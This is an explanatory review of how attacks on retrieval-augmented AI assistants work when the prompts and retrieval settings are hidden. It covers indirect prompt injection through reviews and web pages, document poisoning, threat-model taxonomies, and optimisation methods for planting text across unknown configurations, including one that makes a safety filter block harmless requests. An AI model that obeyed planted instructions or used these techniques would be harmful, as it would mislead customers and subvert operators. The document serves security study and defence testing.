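# Attacks on AI assistants whose prompts, query rewriting and retrieval settings are hidden: the assumption, the evidence and the testing of defences

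## What is hidden inside a commercial AI assistant?

An AI assistant, such as a customer-service chatbot or ChatGPT with web search, is a product built around a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The company that runs the assistant, its operator, chooses the model, writes standing instructions for it, decides which documents the assistant may draw on, and sets up the software that finds a suitable passage for each question. Together, these choices make up the deployment configuration. Customers using the chat box see almost none of it.

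Assistants of this kind attract attackers. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, published a new list for language-model applications. Practitioners ranked prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, first for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The list also includes data and model poisoning, weaknesses in vector search and the exposure of hidden context, SC Media reported. Researchers who study these attacks often assume that the attacker cannot see the deployment configuration, though they differ on how much of it they treat as unknown.

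Assistants that answer from documents mostly rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages for each question and gives them to the model along with the question. In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) analysed three popular RAG toolkits (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack) and derived a common architecture with two halves. One half prepares documents in advance, and the other runs each time a user asks a question. An invented outdoor clothing shop can illustrate both.

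### How a document gets in

The shop's assistant draws on the returns policy, the delivery page and the reviews that customers write on the product pages. Suppose a customer's review says that a rain jacket runs a size small, that the customer sent it back in the second week, and that the refund took five days.

First, a downloader copies the review unchanged into the assistant's collection, next to the shop's own pages. Then a splitter cuts every document into chunks, because retrieving a whole document would bring in a lot of irrelevant text. De Stefano and colleagues describe how LangChain's splitter cuts at line breaks, then at spaces if a piece is still too long, and truncates whatever remains over the limit. Neighbouring chunks usually overlap because a cut can fall in the middle of an answer.

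Default chunk sizes differ between vendors. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* gives a default of 800 tokens with an overlap of 400. *How content chunking works for knowledge bases*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, gives a default of about 300 tokens for the Bedrock service. A returns policy of 1,600 tokens would become roughly three overlapping chunks under OpenAI's default and about six under AWS's. The 30-day rule and its exception for sale items might then share a chunk in one shop's assistant but not in another's, while the short review would stay in one piece in both.

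The last step is indexing, which stores each chunk in a searchable form. Older methods such as BM25 match words. Dense retrievers use an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. OpenAI gives the example of a question about when people went to the moon. A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores highest on semantic similarity, at 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on word overlap but 28% on semantic similarity. Many systems combine the two methods.

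### How a question gets answered

Another customer now types: "I got a rain jacket from you three weeks ago and it's too small. Can I still send it back?"

The assistant may use query rewriting, which replaces that sentence with one or more new search queries, such as "return period jacket wrong size". Some rewriters also use information the customer never typed in this conversation, such as a location or a saved preference.

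The retriever then scores the chunks in the index against the rewritten query. With a dense retriever the usual score is cosine similarity, which for a query vector u and a chunk vector v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), a number between −1 and 1. The retriever passes on only the k highest-scoring chunks, called the top-k. The default k is five in Bedrock, according to AWS's *Configure and customize queries and response generation*, and six in the prototype that De Stefano and colleagues built. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the documentation of a service with a shutdown date of August 2026, gives up to 20 for the GPT-4 models. Whether a chunk is selected depends on the other chunks in the index, so the same jacket review might be selected in a shop with four passages about returns but not in a shop with fifty.

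Some assistants add a reranker between the search and the final selection. The retriever searches the whole collection, so it gives up some accuracy for speed. The reranker is a slower, more accurate model that puts a shortlist of retrieved chunks into a better order. In the architecture De Stefano and colleagues describe, the system cuts the shortlist to k chunks after this reordering.

The surviving chunks go into a prompt template, the fixed pattern with slots for instructions, retrieved text and the user's question. At the top stands the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. With k set to 3, the model in the shop's assistant would finally read something like this:

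> You are the help assistant of an outdoor clothing shop. Be brief and polite. Answer only from the passages below. If they do not settle the question, refer the customer to the service desk.
>
> Passage 1 (returns policy): Customers may return unworn items within 30 days of delivery. We refund the original means of payment.
>
> Passage 2 (returns policy): For sale items we offer an exchange or a voucher instead of a refund.
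>
> Passage 3 (customer review, rain jacket): Runs a size small. I sent mine back in the second week and had my money five days later.
>
> Question: I got a rain jacket from you three weeks ago and it's too small. Can I still send it back?

The customer typed only the last of these lines, and a stranger wrote the third passage, but the model receives all of it as a single stream of tokens. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, trace prompt injection to this property: at run time, nothing forces the model to treat trusted instructions differently from other content. The labels in the example don't change this, because they are also just text. Training can teach a model to favour the operator's instructions, and Ahmed and colleagues cite work in which such training improved resistance, but it creates only a tendency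 and can't guarantee that the model will ignore injected instructions.

The model uses this prompt to generate its answer, presumably that the customer has another week or so, provided the jacket is unworn and was not in the sale. The same prompt can produce a different answer next time, depending on a randomness setting called temperature.

### The pipeline in symbols

Write *q* for the user's question, *D* for the document collection and *a* for the answer. Each component gets one letter: *W* for the query rewriter, *C* for the splitter that cuts documents into chunks, *R* for the retriever with its index, *ρ* for the reranker, *s* for the system prompt, *T* for the prompt template and *M* for the model. The evidence *E* that reaches the prompt, and the answer, are then

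E = top_k( ρ( R( W(q), C(D) ) ) )

a = M( T( s, E, q ) )

From the inside out, the first line splits the collection, searches it with the rewritten question, reorders the results and keeps the best k. The second line fills the template and runs the model. In an assistant without a rewriter, W(q) = q, and without a reranker, ρ leaves the order unchanged. The whole assistant is one function F_φ(q, D) = a, where φ = (W, C, R, ρ, k, s, T, M) is the deployment configuration. An outsider can influence q or D, while the operator holds φ.

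Published attack papers tend to use shorter versions of the formula above. *PLEAK* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which studies the theft of system prompts, leaves out retrieval and treats an application as the model applied to the system prompt joined to the query. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a retriever that returns the top k documents, and joins the system prompt, documents and query into one input. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence, in which the system embeds the query, retrieves documents and lets the model act. None of these formulas has a term for a rewriter or a reranker, though real products often have both. OpenAI documented a file search that rewrote the query, broke complex questions into parallel searches, ran keyword and semantic search together and reranked the results, all without extra work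 by the developer. Results obtained on the shorter pipelines may or may not carry over to such products.

Even the longer formula is a simplification, because it assumes that all the chunks go into one prompt, a method LangChain's documentation calls "stuff". De Stefano and colleagues list three alternatives in the same toolkit. The model can draft an answer from the first chunk and revise it with each further one; answer from every chunk separately and merge the results; or answer from every chunk separately, score each answer and keep the best. In all three, M runs several times, and a planted passage appears alongside different text on each run.

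### Who sets each part, and who can see it

The table takes the shop as an operator that builds on a hosted platform and shows customers an answer with links to its sources.

| Component | Who sets it | What a customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter W | The platform supplies it; the shop may switch it on or edit its instructions | Normally nothing |
| Splitter C | The shop, often by keeping the platform's default | Nothing |
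| Retriever R and number k | The shop within the platform's limits, or the platform's defaults | Links to some sources, no scores |
| Reranker ρ | The shop decides whether to use one; the platform may pick the model | Nothing |
| System prompt s | The shop | Nothing, unless the shop publishes it |
| Template T | The platform's default, which the shop may rewrite | Nothing |
| Model M | The shop, from the vendor's range | Sometimes a name |
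| Collection D | The shop picks the sources; outsiders write some of the texts | Whatever is public anyway |

Secrecy is partly the developer's choice. In a 2024 study of Poe, a platform that hosts many small assistants, Hui and colleagues found that developers had set the system prompt to confidential in 3,945 of 7,165 applications (55%). Developers often regard a good system prompt as intellectual property, which explains the secrecy better than worry about attacks does.

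The shop's developer sees much more than the customer. OpenAI's example response for its current file search tool includes the rewritten query and the file citations, although the field for the search results is empty. Google also gives developers the queries that its Gemini model wrote for a web search, along with the citations. ChatGPT users get citations and a list of sources, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*.

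Operators do not see everything either, so even the person in charge of φ may be unable to write all of it down. OpenAI chooses which ranker runs when the setting is "auto", and Bedrock chooses the search strategy by default. If the vendor replaces a component, a shop's assistant could start selecting different passages even though the shop has changed nothing.

### Two places to attack from

An attacker can type to the assistant or write something that it will later read. The person typing controls q and sees a. Someone who writes a document controls one item in D, and usually neither knows what other people will ask nor sees the answers. The shop's reviewer is in this second position, as is anyone with a website that a search-enabled assistant can crawl. To be eligible for ChatGPT's search results, a site only has to allow OpenAI's search crawler, though OpenAI does not promise placement.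 One person can also do both, by posting a review and then opening the chat as a customer to see the answers.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types a message into the chat box that makes the model follow it instead of the system prompt. The message might tell the model to drop its assigned role or reveal its instructions. In the shop's case, the damage mostly stays within the attacker's own conversation, unless the assistant can access other people's data or take actions.

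In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the assistant later reads while serving someone else. When the victim asks an innocent question, the assistant retrieves the planted text the same way it retrieves a legitimate document, such as a returns policy. Ahmed and colleagues list product reviews, support tickets and indexed web pages as places where attackers can plant instructions, and stress that a single document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. A filter that inspects only what users type will miss the attack.

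Poisoning means adding false or manipulative documents to the collection from which an assistant retrieves. It overlaps with indirect injection, and authors distinguish the two differently; Ahmed and colleagues treat poisoning as one way of delivering an injection. But a poisoned document need not contain an instruction. A plausible page that wrongly states that the shop accepts returns for 90 days would also mislead the model. In an example from De Stefano and colleagues, an attacker emails a user of Google's Gemini, posing as a known contact and announcing a new address. When the user later asks for the contact's address, the assistant gives the attacker's. In an older sense, poisoning means corrupting a model's training data, which changes M but not D.

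An attack through a document succeeds only if the system retrieves the planted document and the answer then agrees with the attacker's claim. Chen and colleagues score each condition as 1 or 0 for each question, counting the document as retrieved if it ranks in the top k. Retrieval is harder to achieve than early demonstrations suggested, since many of them put the malicious text directly into the model's input. Chang and colleagues tested ordinary malicious text, not tuned for search, on 11 standard retrieval collections and found that natural questions never retrieved it. Their own method gets the text retrieved by adding a short optimised prefix, but it needs access to the embedding model.

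Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal is reached. For a document attack that requires both steps, it factors into

ASR = P(retrieved) × P(goal reached | retrieved)

Suppose a planted review enters the prompt in 10% of trials and steers the answer in 80% of those. The end-to-end attack success rate (ASR) is 8%. Researchers who placed the same review in the prompt by hand would report 80%, and both figures would be correct.

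An attack success rate (ASR) depends as much on the stated goal of the attack as on the denominator. Ahmed and colleagues report that their three-layer defence cut the average ASR across three models from 71.4% to 11.3%. They count three different goals: overriding the operator's instructions, leaking confidential data, and producing output that policy forbids. De Stefano and colleagues found that most of the attacks they ran end to end settled at an ASR of around 40%. This could rise to 60% if they also counted answers that contained both the attacker's claim and the correct one, such as telling a customer that the return period is 30 days, or possibly 90.

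## What exactly is the attacker assumed not to know?

Researchers usually call an attacker white-box if the attacker has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and black-box otherwise. These labels work well enough for a single model, but the shop's assistant may contain four models (for rewriting, retrieval, reranking and answering) and many settings, and researchers apply the labels to such systems in different ways.

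Papers define "black-box" access differently. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 studies on prompt security, defines it as input-output interaction only, which is what a customer has through the shop's chat window. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which presents an attack that later papers often use for comparison, reserves the term for an attacker who can query neither the retriever nor the answering model. The customer has too much access to meet that definition.

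What the attacker is assumed not to know can change even when one paper adopts another's threat model. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who knows nothing about the target's document processing, retriever, model or settings, and cannot query the target. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), which proposes a defence, adopts this threat model by name, but its attacker has "black-box knowledge" of the retriever type, the preprocessing steps and the model family, and so might know how the shop splits its documents.

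### Five questions in place of one label

It is clearer to ask five things about any attacker:

1. Do they have the weights of any model in the pipeline?
2. Do they know the deployment configuration φ?
3. Do they know what users will ask (q)?
4. Do they know which documents the collection D contains?
5. Can they query the assistant and see its answers (a)?

Attackers who have model parameters rarely have those of every model in the system. The white-box attacker of Zou and colleagues has the retriever's parameters but can't query the answering model or read the document collection. The white-box attacker in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) has only the reranker's parameters and doesn't know the retriever, the answering model or the legitimate documents.

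Papers also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the configuration. *RefineRAG* (2026) rules out knowledge of the victim's specific configuration but lets the attacker use general knowledge of how RAG works. Other threat models don't cover every setting. For example, Zou and colleagues specify what their attacker knows about the database, the retriever and the answering model, but not whether the attacker knows the system prompt or the chunk size.

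The attacker may know the exact wording of users' questions, have a sample of questions on a topic, or know nothing about them. *GuardRAG* (2026), another defence paper, assumes a strong attacker who has both specific user questions and the retriever's detailed parameters. In targeted attacks, "knowing" the question often means choosing it. An attacker can choose to mislead the shop's customers about the return period, but can't control whether a customer writes "Can I still send it back?" or "refund jacket too small".

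The collection matters because a planted text competes with everything else in the index, and an attacker who can add a document may not be able to read the others. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a common threat model for poisoning in which the attacker can write to part of the knowledge source, has no control over users' questions, and has black-box or limited access to the retriever and model. In the shop's case, the attacker could learn part of D without any leak by reading the public returns policy and the other reviews, but could not read an internal note to service staff.

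The last question is whether the attacker gets feedback. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them partly by query access. An attacker with interactive access can adjust each attempt based on earlier ones, though rate limits, costs and the risk of arousing suspicion may restrict the number of attempts. An attacker without interactive access has at most one-way communication with the target, through an unwitting victim. The paper's example is a malware author who can't test a file against the victim's detector. Someone who attacks an AI assistant by posting a review, without ever opening the chat, is in much the same position.

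Suya and colleagues also grade the feedback by its detail, from a bare label to confidence scores for the top few labels to scores for all of them. A chat answer with no scores is closest to the bare label, although links to sources could show an attacker whether the assistant retrieved a planted page. Older terminology also obscured these differences. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, describes "zero-knowledge" attackers who can query the system and receive labels or scores, and notes that they also know something about the features and the training data.

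### Publish one document and see nothing

In the strictest case, which Chen and colleagues adopt in *MIRAGE*, the attacker doesn't know the collection, the retriever, the model, the system prompt or the users' questions. The attacker in *MIRAGE* can act on the target only by inserting a single document. To write it, the attacker may use a legitimate public document and surrogate models, which stand in for the target's hidden ones.

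Suppose *f* is the fact that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and *f′* is the false claim that it accepts them for 90. The attacker wants the document *d* that maximises

E_{q∼Q(f)} [ I_ret(q, d) · I_gen(q, f′, d) ]

Here Q(f) is the distribution of questions that real customers might ask about the return period. I_ret is 1 if *d* is retrieved, I_gen is 1 if the answer agrees with *f′*, and each is otherwise 0. The expression is therefore the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over customers' questions. The attacker can't calculate any part of it because Q(f) is hidden, I_ret depends on the unseen retrieval settings and the competing documents, and I_gen also depends on the system prompt, the template and the model.

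Many attacks described as black-box relax only one of these conditions, by letting the attacker know the question. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) lets the attacker insert one document of at most 100 words. The attacker knows the target question, its correct answer and the false answer to promote, but not the retriever's ranking behaviour, the model's weights, the system prompt, the decoding settings, the other documents, other users' questions or which defence is active.

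Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in *ToxicRAG* and state it with unusual care, pointing out that an attacker who can't see inside the victim's RAG system may still know other useful things. The attacker knows the target questions and answers, and uses a surrogate model to check whether a draft produces the false answer. This process uses no output from the victim's system.

A small test collection can make an attacker's ignorance of its contents seem less of a handicap than it would be in practice. Lu and colleagues report attack success rates of 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions people typed into a search engine. But their main experiment indexed only 115 to 127 legitimate passages from a collection of 2,681,468 documents. With so few competing passages, an attacker would lose little by not knowing the collection, and Lu and colleagues warn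 against treating the result as a test of retrieval over the full collection.

*InceptionRAG* (2026) relaxes a different condition by giving the attacker access to the language model, M, through its public interface. It still describes the setting as "strict black-box" because the attacker has no parameters, gradients or token probabilities. The attacker gets feedback about M but not necessarily about the whole assistant, F_φ. For example, an attacker could learn how the vendor's model responds to a false claim about returns without learning whether the shop's retriever would select the claim or how the shop's system prompt would change the response.

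### How *MIRAGE* compares earlier attacks

Chen and colleagues compare what their own attack requires with what twelve earlier ones require (counting two versions each of PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG). They sort the twelve into three groups. AgentPoison, BadRAG and TrojanRAG associate a planted document with a trigger in the user's question. CorpusPoisoning, LIAR, GARAG and the white-box versions of PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG tune the document using the retriever's gradients or its outputs. (Gradients, which an attacker computes from the retriever's weights, show which changes to a text would raise its score.) PARADOX, DIGA and the black-box versions of PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG don't need this access but rely on knowledge of the questions.

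The table below groups attacks with identical requirements.

| Attack | Retriever's gradients | Retriever's outputs | Altering the user's question | Exact question | Topic or sample questions | Other documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, BadRAG, TrojanRAG | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CorpusPoisoning | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG, white-box | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
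| GARAG | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| LIAR | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG, black-box | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| PARADOX | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| DIGA | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| MIRAGE | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Seven of the twelve earlier attacks need the retriever's gradients. Eleven need some knowledge of users' questions, and the exception, LIAR, needs gradients and knowledge of other documents instead.

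BadRAG appears to need the most. Chen and colleagues argue that triggers are impractical because the attacker must get them into the user's question. This objection is fair when the trigger is a secret code word. But according to the survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), BadRAG can also use ordinary terms from a topic as triggers, such as "Governor" and "Red States" for the topic "Republican". People interested in the topic would type these words anyway, so the "yes" under altering the user's question seems too strict for this version of the attack.

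In the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, the attacker needs to know only the exact target question. Each planted text combines a copy of that question, which gets the text retrieved, with a passage that supports the false answer. Zou and colleagues report an attack success rate of 97% on Natural Questions after adding five such texts per question to the full collection of 2,681,468 texts. They needed no model weights or feedback, so knowing the question can evidently make up for not knowing much else about the system.

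*Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DIGA, an attack that needs a set of sample questions but not the exact question. It recombines and mutates word sequences, favouring those whose vectors lie closest to the average vector of the sample questions. The attacker needs an embedding model to produce these vectors, so Chen and colleagues are right that DIGA does not need the retriever's outputs only if the attacker uses their own model. The attack is then much less effective. Wang and colleagues planted 50 passages in NFCorpus, a medical search collection. At least one of these passages reached the top 20 results for 44.3% of questions on the retriever used to build them, but for 7.3%, 0.4% and 2.9% on three others.

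Chen and colleagues' comparison has no column for the system prompt, the prompt template, the splitter or the number of chunks retrieved. Its column for outputs covers what the retriever returns, such as vectors or scores, not the answers a customer reads. An attack with "no" in every column may therefore still depend on other parts of the configuration.

Ranking the attacks by their published attack success rates would also be a mistake, because the attackers start with different knowledge. Suya and colleagues showed this for two attacks on image classifiers. One seemed weaker than the other, but when they gave it the surrogate models that its rival's threat model allowed, the claim that the rival was better no longer held.

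### Four formal types of adversary

In *RAG Security and Privacy*, Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) propose what they believe is the first formal threat model for RAG. They classify adversaries by access to the models and by prior knowledge of the data. An Observer can send queries and read outputs. An Insider has full or partial access to internals such as the retriever's weights, the document embeddings and the generator's parameters. Either is called Unaware if it has no prior knowledge of the training data or the document collection, and Aware if it has at least some.

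The Unaware Observer is the weakest of the four, yet even this adversary can query the system. A reviewer who posts a text and sees nothing therefore falls outside the scheme. This is odd, because the same paper's definition of poisoning doesn't require any queries. If D_poi is the set of planted documents and D′ the collection after the attacker has added them, poisoning succeeds for a trigger question q* when

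R(q*; D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅

That is, the retriever returns at least one planted document. The blind reviewer can meet this condition without being any of the four adversaries. (The definition also counts retrieval alone as success, whereas Chen and colleagues require the answer to change as well.)

The types don't record whether the attacker knows the configuration either. An Observer who has read the shop's system prompt has the same type as one who hasn't. "Insider" is a misleading name for someone who downloads a public retriever that the shop happens to use, since this person has the weights but no inside access to the shop.

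### Three hard cases

The five questions are more useful if they also work for attackers who fit neither label. The table compares three such attackers with the publisher in the strictest case.

| Attacker | Weights | Configuration | Users' questions | Collection | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher, strictest case | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unseen |
| Supplier of the retriever | Retriever's | Retriever known, system prompt unknown | Target question chosen | Can't inspect it | Unseen |
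| Reader of the framework's documentation | Any public default model | A guess from the defaults | Unknown | Unknown | Unseen |
| Paying customer | None | Mostly unknown | Own questions only | Public pages and cited sources | Seen in own chat |

*DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a tampered retriever on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and waits for operators to adopt it. The attacker controls the retriever's weights completely but can't read the existing collection, query the deployed model or see the operator's system prompt.

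The system prompt, which the attacker can't see, greatly affects whether an attack succeeds. Dai and colleagues report that commonly used system prompts cut the average success rate of earlier attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded 91% of the time on GPT-4o mini when the prompt asked for a short answer, but 44% of the time when it told the model to check the retrieved text and draw on real-world knowledge. Recall of the malicious text was 96%, so poor retrieval doesn't explain the lower rate. An attacker who knows everything about the retriever therefore still knows little about what the answering model will do with the text it receives. Dai and colleagues do give their attacker some knowledge of prompts. It can practise against common patterns from papers and public code, but it can't see the operator's prompt.

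An attacker who knows the open-source framework has a different kind of partial knowledge. Zou and colleagues justify their white-box setting by citing ChatRTX, an NVIDIA RAG product whose default retriever is public, so anyone can download it and tune a text to it. But the attacker doesn't know whether a particular operator kept the default, and the attack can fail if the guess is wrong. Wang and colleagues also tested HotFlip, which uses gradients to replace words one at a time. Its passages reached the top 20 for 71.2% of questions on the retriever they were tuned to, and for none on the three others. Knowledge of defaults is therefore best recorded as a guess with some chance of being right.

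A paying customer can't see the model's weights or the settings, but can see its answers. This is a realistic attacker for the shop, since anyone can post a review, ask about returns the next day, and revise the review if the answer hasn't changed. Arzanipour and colleagues would classify the customer as an Unaware Observer at first. But they count previously generated outputs as prior knowledge, so a customer who has saved old answers might already qualify as Aware.

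An attacker who uses the assistant as a customer may not see the results the victim would. A query rewriter that uses location or saved preferences could turn the same question into different searches for the attacker and the victim. The attacker also gets no feedback from an assistant that only the victim can open, such as one that reads a company's internal documents or someone's email. The assumption of no feedback is much more plausible for these assistants than for a public help desk.

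### Is ignorance the realistic assumption?

Chen and colleagues argue that attackers of real systems rarely have white-box access or know users' exact questions. Hu and colleagues add that attackers often don't know how the target will cut up a document. A fuller argument for assuming ignorance of the configuration would run as follows:

1. Operators keep most of the configuration to themselves.
2. Configurations vary, so an attacker can't infer one assistant's settings from another's.
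3. Someone who only publishes a document sees no answers, and so can't discover the settings by trial and error.
4. The hidden settings affect whether an attack succeeds.
5. Therefore, a test in which the attacker tunes a text to the exact configuration under test overstates what a typical outsider could achieve.

The objection to premise 1 is that attackers can learn the settings. Researchers have built attacks that extract hidden system prompts, and the operators of nearly half the Poe applications that Hui and colleagues studied didn't hide theirs. The premise is safer for components that never appear in a conversation, such as the splitter.

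Engineering practice gives some support to premise 2. Hu and colleagues describe operators choosing the chunk size and the number of retrieved chunks by testing on a small validation set, so the best values depend on the documents. But an operator in a hurry may accept every default, and an attacker who has read the documentation would then guess the settings correctly. Premise 3 fails whenever the attacker can also become a customer.

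Premise 4 is well supported for the attacks that Dai and colleagues tested, but it doesn't hold equally for every attack, because an attacker whose text works under most configurations doesn't need to know which one is in use. *MIRAGE* and *Confundo* argue most strongly that attackers lack this knowledge, but both also try to show that attacks can succeed without it by using such text.

Zou and colleagues make a more basic objection, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its algorithm secret. Someone who accepts all four premises about typical attackers may still want a defence that holds against an unusual one, such as a former employee who remembers the settings. The dispute is partly about what a test is for. To estimate how often hostile reviewers would succeed, the shop should test attackers who know what reviewers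 usually know, but to find out whether its defence would hold if the settings leaked, it has to give them to the test attacker.

Researchers can't yet quantify the difference in general. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) notes that the attacker's access, the underlying model and the origin of the data all affect how severe an attack is, but that nobody has systematically studied how these factors interact. For example, the shop can't yet calculate an expected ASR from knowing that an attacker lacks the system prompt but can read the answers.

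## How can an attack be planned against settings the attacker cannot see?

An attacker who can't see the shop's deployment configuration can guess it. The chunk size is probably a few hundred tokens, the retriever is probably one of a handful of popular embedding models, and the system prompt probably includes instructions to be brief and rely on the passages. The attacker can build several imitations of the assistant, called surrogate systems, from different combinations of these guesses, try a planted text on each, and keep the version that succeeds on most of them. If the surrogates are similar enough to the real assistant, the text should work there too, even if the attacker never learns which guesses were right.

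### The average case and the worst case

Let G be the attacker's guess, a probability distribution over plausible configurations, and let S(d, φ) be the attack success rate (ASR) of a planted document *d* under configuration φ. The average-case objective is to find the document with the highest expected success rate:

max_d E_{φ∼G} [ S(d, φ) ]

The worst-case objective does without probabilities. It takes a set Φ of configurations that the attacker considers possible, and maximises the success rate under the least favourable one:

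max_d min_{φ∈Φ} S(d, φ)

An attacker cannot try every configuration, so they sample a limited number of surrogates from G and average over them, which adds some sampling error.

The choice of objective matters. Suppose, for example, the attacker has drafted three versions of a false review and thinks the shop uses one of four prompt templates, all equally likely.

| Invented text | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Mean | Minimum |
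|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 27.5% | 5% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20% | 72.5% | 20% |

Researchers who tested only under template 1 would rank text A first. Text B has a higher mean and a higher minimum than A, so an attacker who doesn't know the template should prefer B under either objective. The objectives disagree only about text C, which has the highest mean but does poorly under one template.

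The ranking also depends on G. If the attacker believes with probability *p* that the shop kept template 1, text A's expected success rate is 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p), which exceeds 60% when *p* is above about 61%. So an attacker who has read the framework's documentation and is fairly sure that the shop kept the defaults may do better with the specialised text.

If G is accurate, the mean is exactly an attacker's chance of success against a single target, so text C is the better choice for an attacker who has only one. The worst case matters more to attackers who don't trust the probabilities, or who need a text that works on every system on a list.

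### A turtle that a classifier labels as a rifle

The average-case objective comes from research on image classifiers. By 2017, researchers could make a classifier mislabel an image by changing its pixels slightly, but the changes often stopped working when someone photographed the image from another angle or in different light. In effect, the camera was a hidden processing step between the attacker's image and the model.

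Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the processing in the optimisation. They called the method expectation over transformation. Let *x* be the original image, *x′* the altered one, *y* the wrong label the attacker wants, and *t* a transformation such as a rotation, drawn from a chosen distribution T. The method looks for

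max_{x′} E_{t∼T} [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · dist( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

The first term rewards a high probability of the wrong label after the transformation, the second penalises visible changes, and λ sets the balance between them. At each step, the program samples transformations, computes how small changes to the image would affect the average score, and adjusts the image to raise that score.

For flat images, Athalye and colleagues sampled rotations of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, changes of scale and brightness, shifts and random noise. They altered 1,000 images and tested each under 1,000 new transformations from the same distribution. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%, and the rate varied much more between objects than it had between images.

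They then printed two objects. They couldn't write down the true distribution of photographs, because that would have required a perfect model of lighting, cameras and printing, so they used a rough approximation. It was good enough that the classifier labelled a printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a printed baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100. This is the most encouraging part of the paper for an attacker of AI assistants, who also has to approximate an unknown distribution.

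The analogy has limits. Athalye and colleagues had the classifier's weights, so only the viewing conditions were unknown, whereas an outsider attacking the shop's assistant may not know any of the models. They could also calculate how each pixel affected the result, even through the simulated rendering. Text consists of separate tokens, and a chunk either makes the top-k or doesn't, so attackers of retrieval systems often have to try discrete changes or train a model by trial and error.

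### When averaging neglects the hard cases

An attacker who averages over surrogates can get a good average score by doing very well on the easy ones. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested a worst-case alternative. The method gives each surrogate a weight and raises the weights of those on which the attack is doing badly. Expectation over transformation is the special case where all the weights stay equal. A further setting allows compromises between averaging and the worst case. When it is very large, the method averages, and as it approaches zero, only the hardest surrogate counts.

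One experiment used altered images of handwritten digits to fool four classifiers. When the attack weighted the classifiers equally, the images fooled the two easier ones at least 98.9% of the time but the harder two only 59% and 65% of the time. Adjusting the weights raised the rates on the harder two to 93% and 94%, and lowered the rates on the easier two by less than one percentage point on average. The share of images that fooled all four rose from 48.17% to 90.16%.

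The mean success rate across the four classifiers also rose, from about 81% to 96%. The equal-weight method can have a lower mean success rate because it minimises the average loss, a numerical score that a program can optimise easily, and a lower average loss doesn't guarantee a higher average success rate. Anyone who attacks surrogate assistants by optimising such a score has the same problem.

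### Planning with invented prompts and documents

Attacks on language models now use the same approach for several kinds of hidden setting. For example, PLeak simulates whole applications to steal system prompts, and MIRAGE generates synthetic questions to stand in for those of real users.

The attacker also may not know the order of the text in the prompt. If the shop's assistant summarises 100 reviews of a jacket, an attacker who wrote one of them doesn't know where it will appear. In *ObliInjection*, Wang, Jia and Gong (2025) tested two earlier injection attacks on Llama-4-17B with one of 100 reviews contaminated. The attacks succeeded 7.0% and 0.2% of the time.

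ObliInjection instead minimises the expected loss over random orders. A language model writes stand-ins for the operator's instruction and the other reviews, so the attacker needs to know only the general nature of the task. The program then shuffles the stand-in reviews with the contaminated one and measures how likely the model is to give the attacker's chosen answer. One hundred reviews have about 10^158 possible orders, so the program can only sample them, and it accumulates its estimates across rounds to reduce noise. Wang, Jia and Gong report success rates close to 100% in most scenarios when one of 6 to 100 segments was contaminated.

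The attack assumes access to the target model's weights if these are public. For closed models such as GPT-4o, the attacker optimises the text on several open models and hopes that it transfers to the closed one, which it did in tests. The attack still worked when the stand-in reviews differed considerably from the real ones in length and meaning.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, used sampling to make a safety filter reject harmless requests. They scored each candidate text on many combinations of a harmless request and an insertion point. Texts of about 30 characters made the filter Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of the harmless requests kept out of the optimisation. Their attacker could modify the prompt template, so the main unknown was what the user would type.

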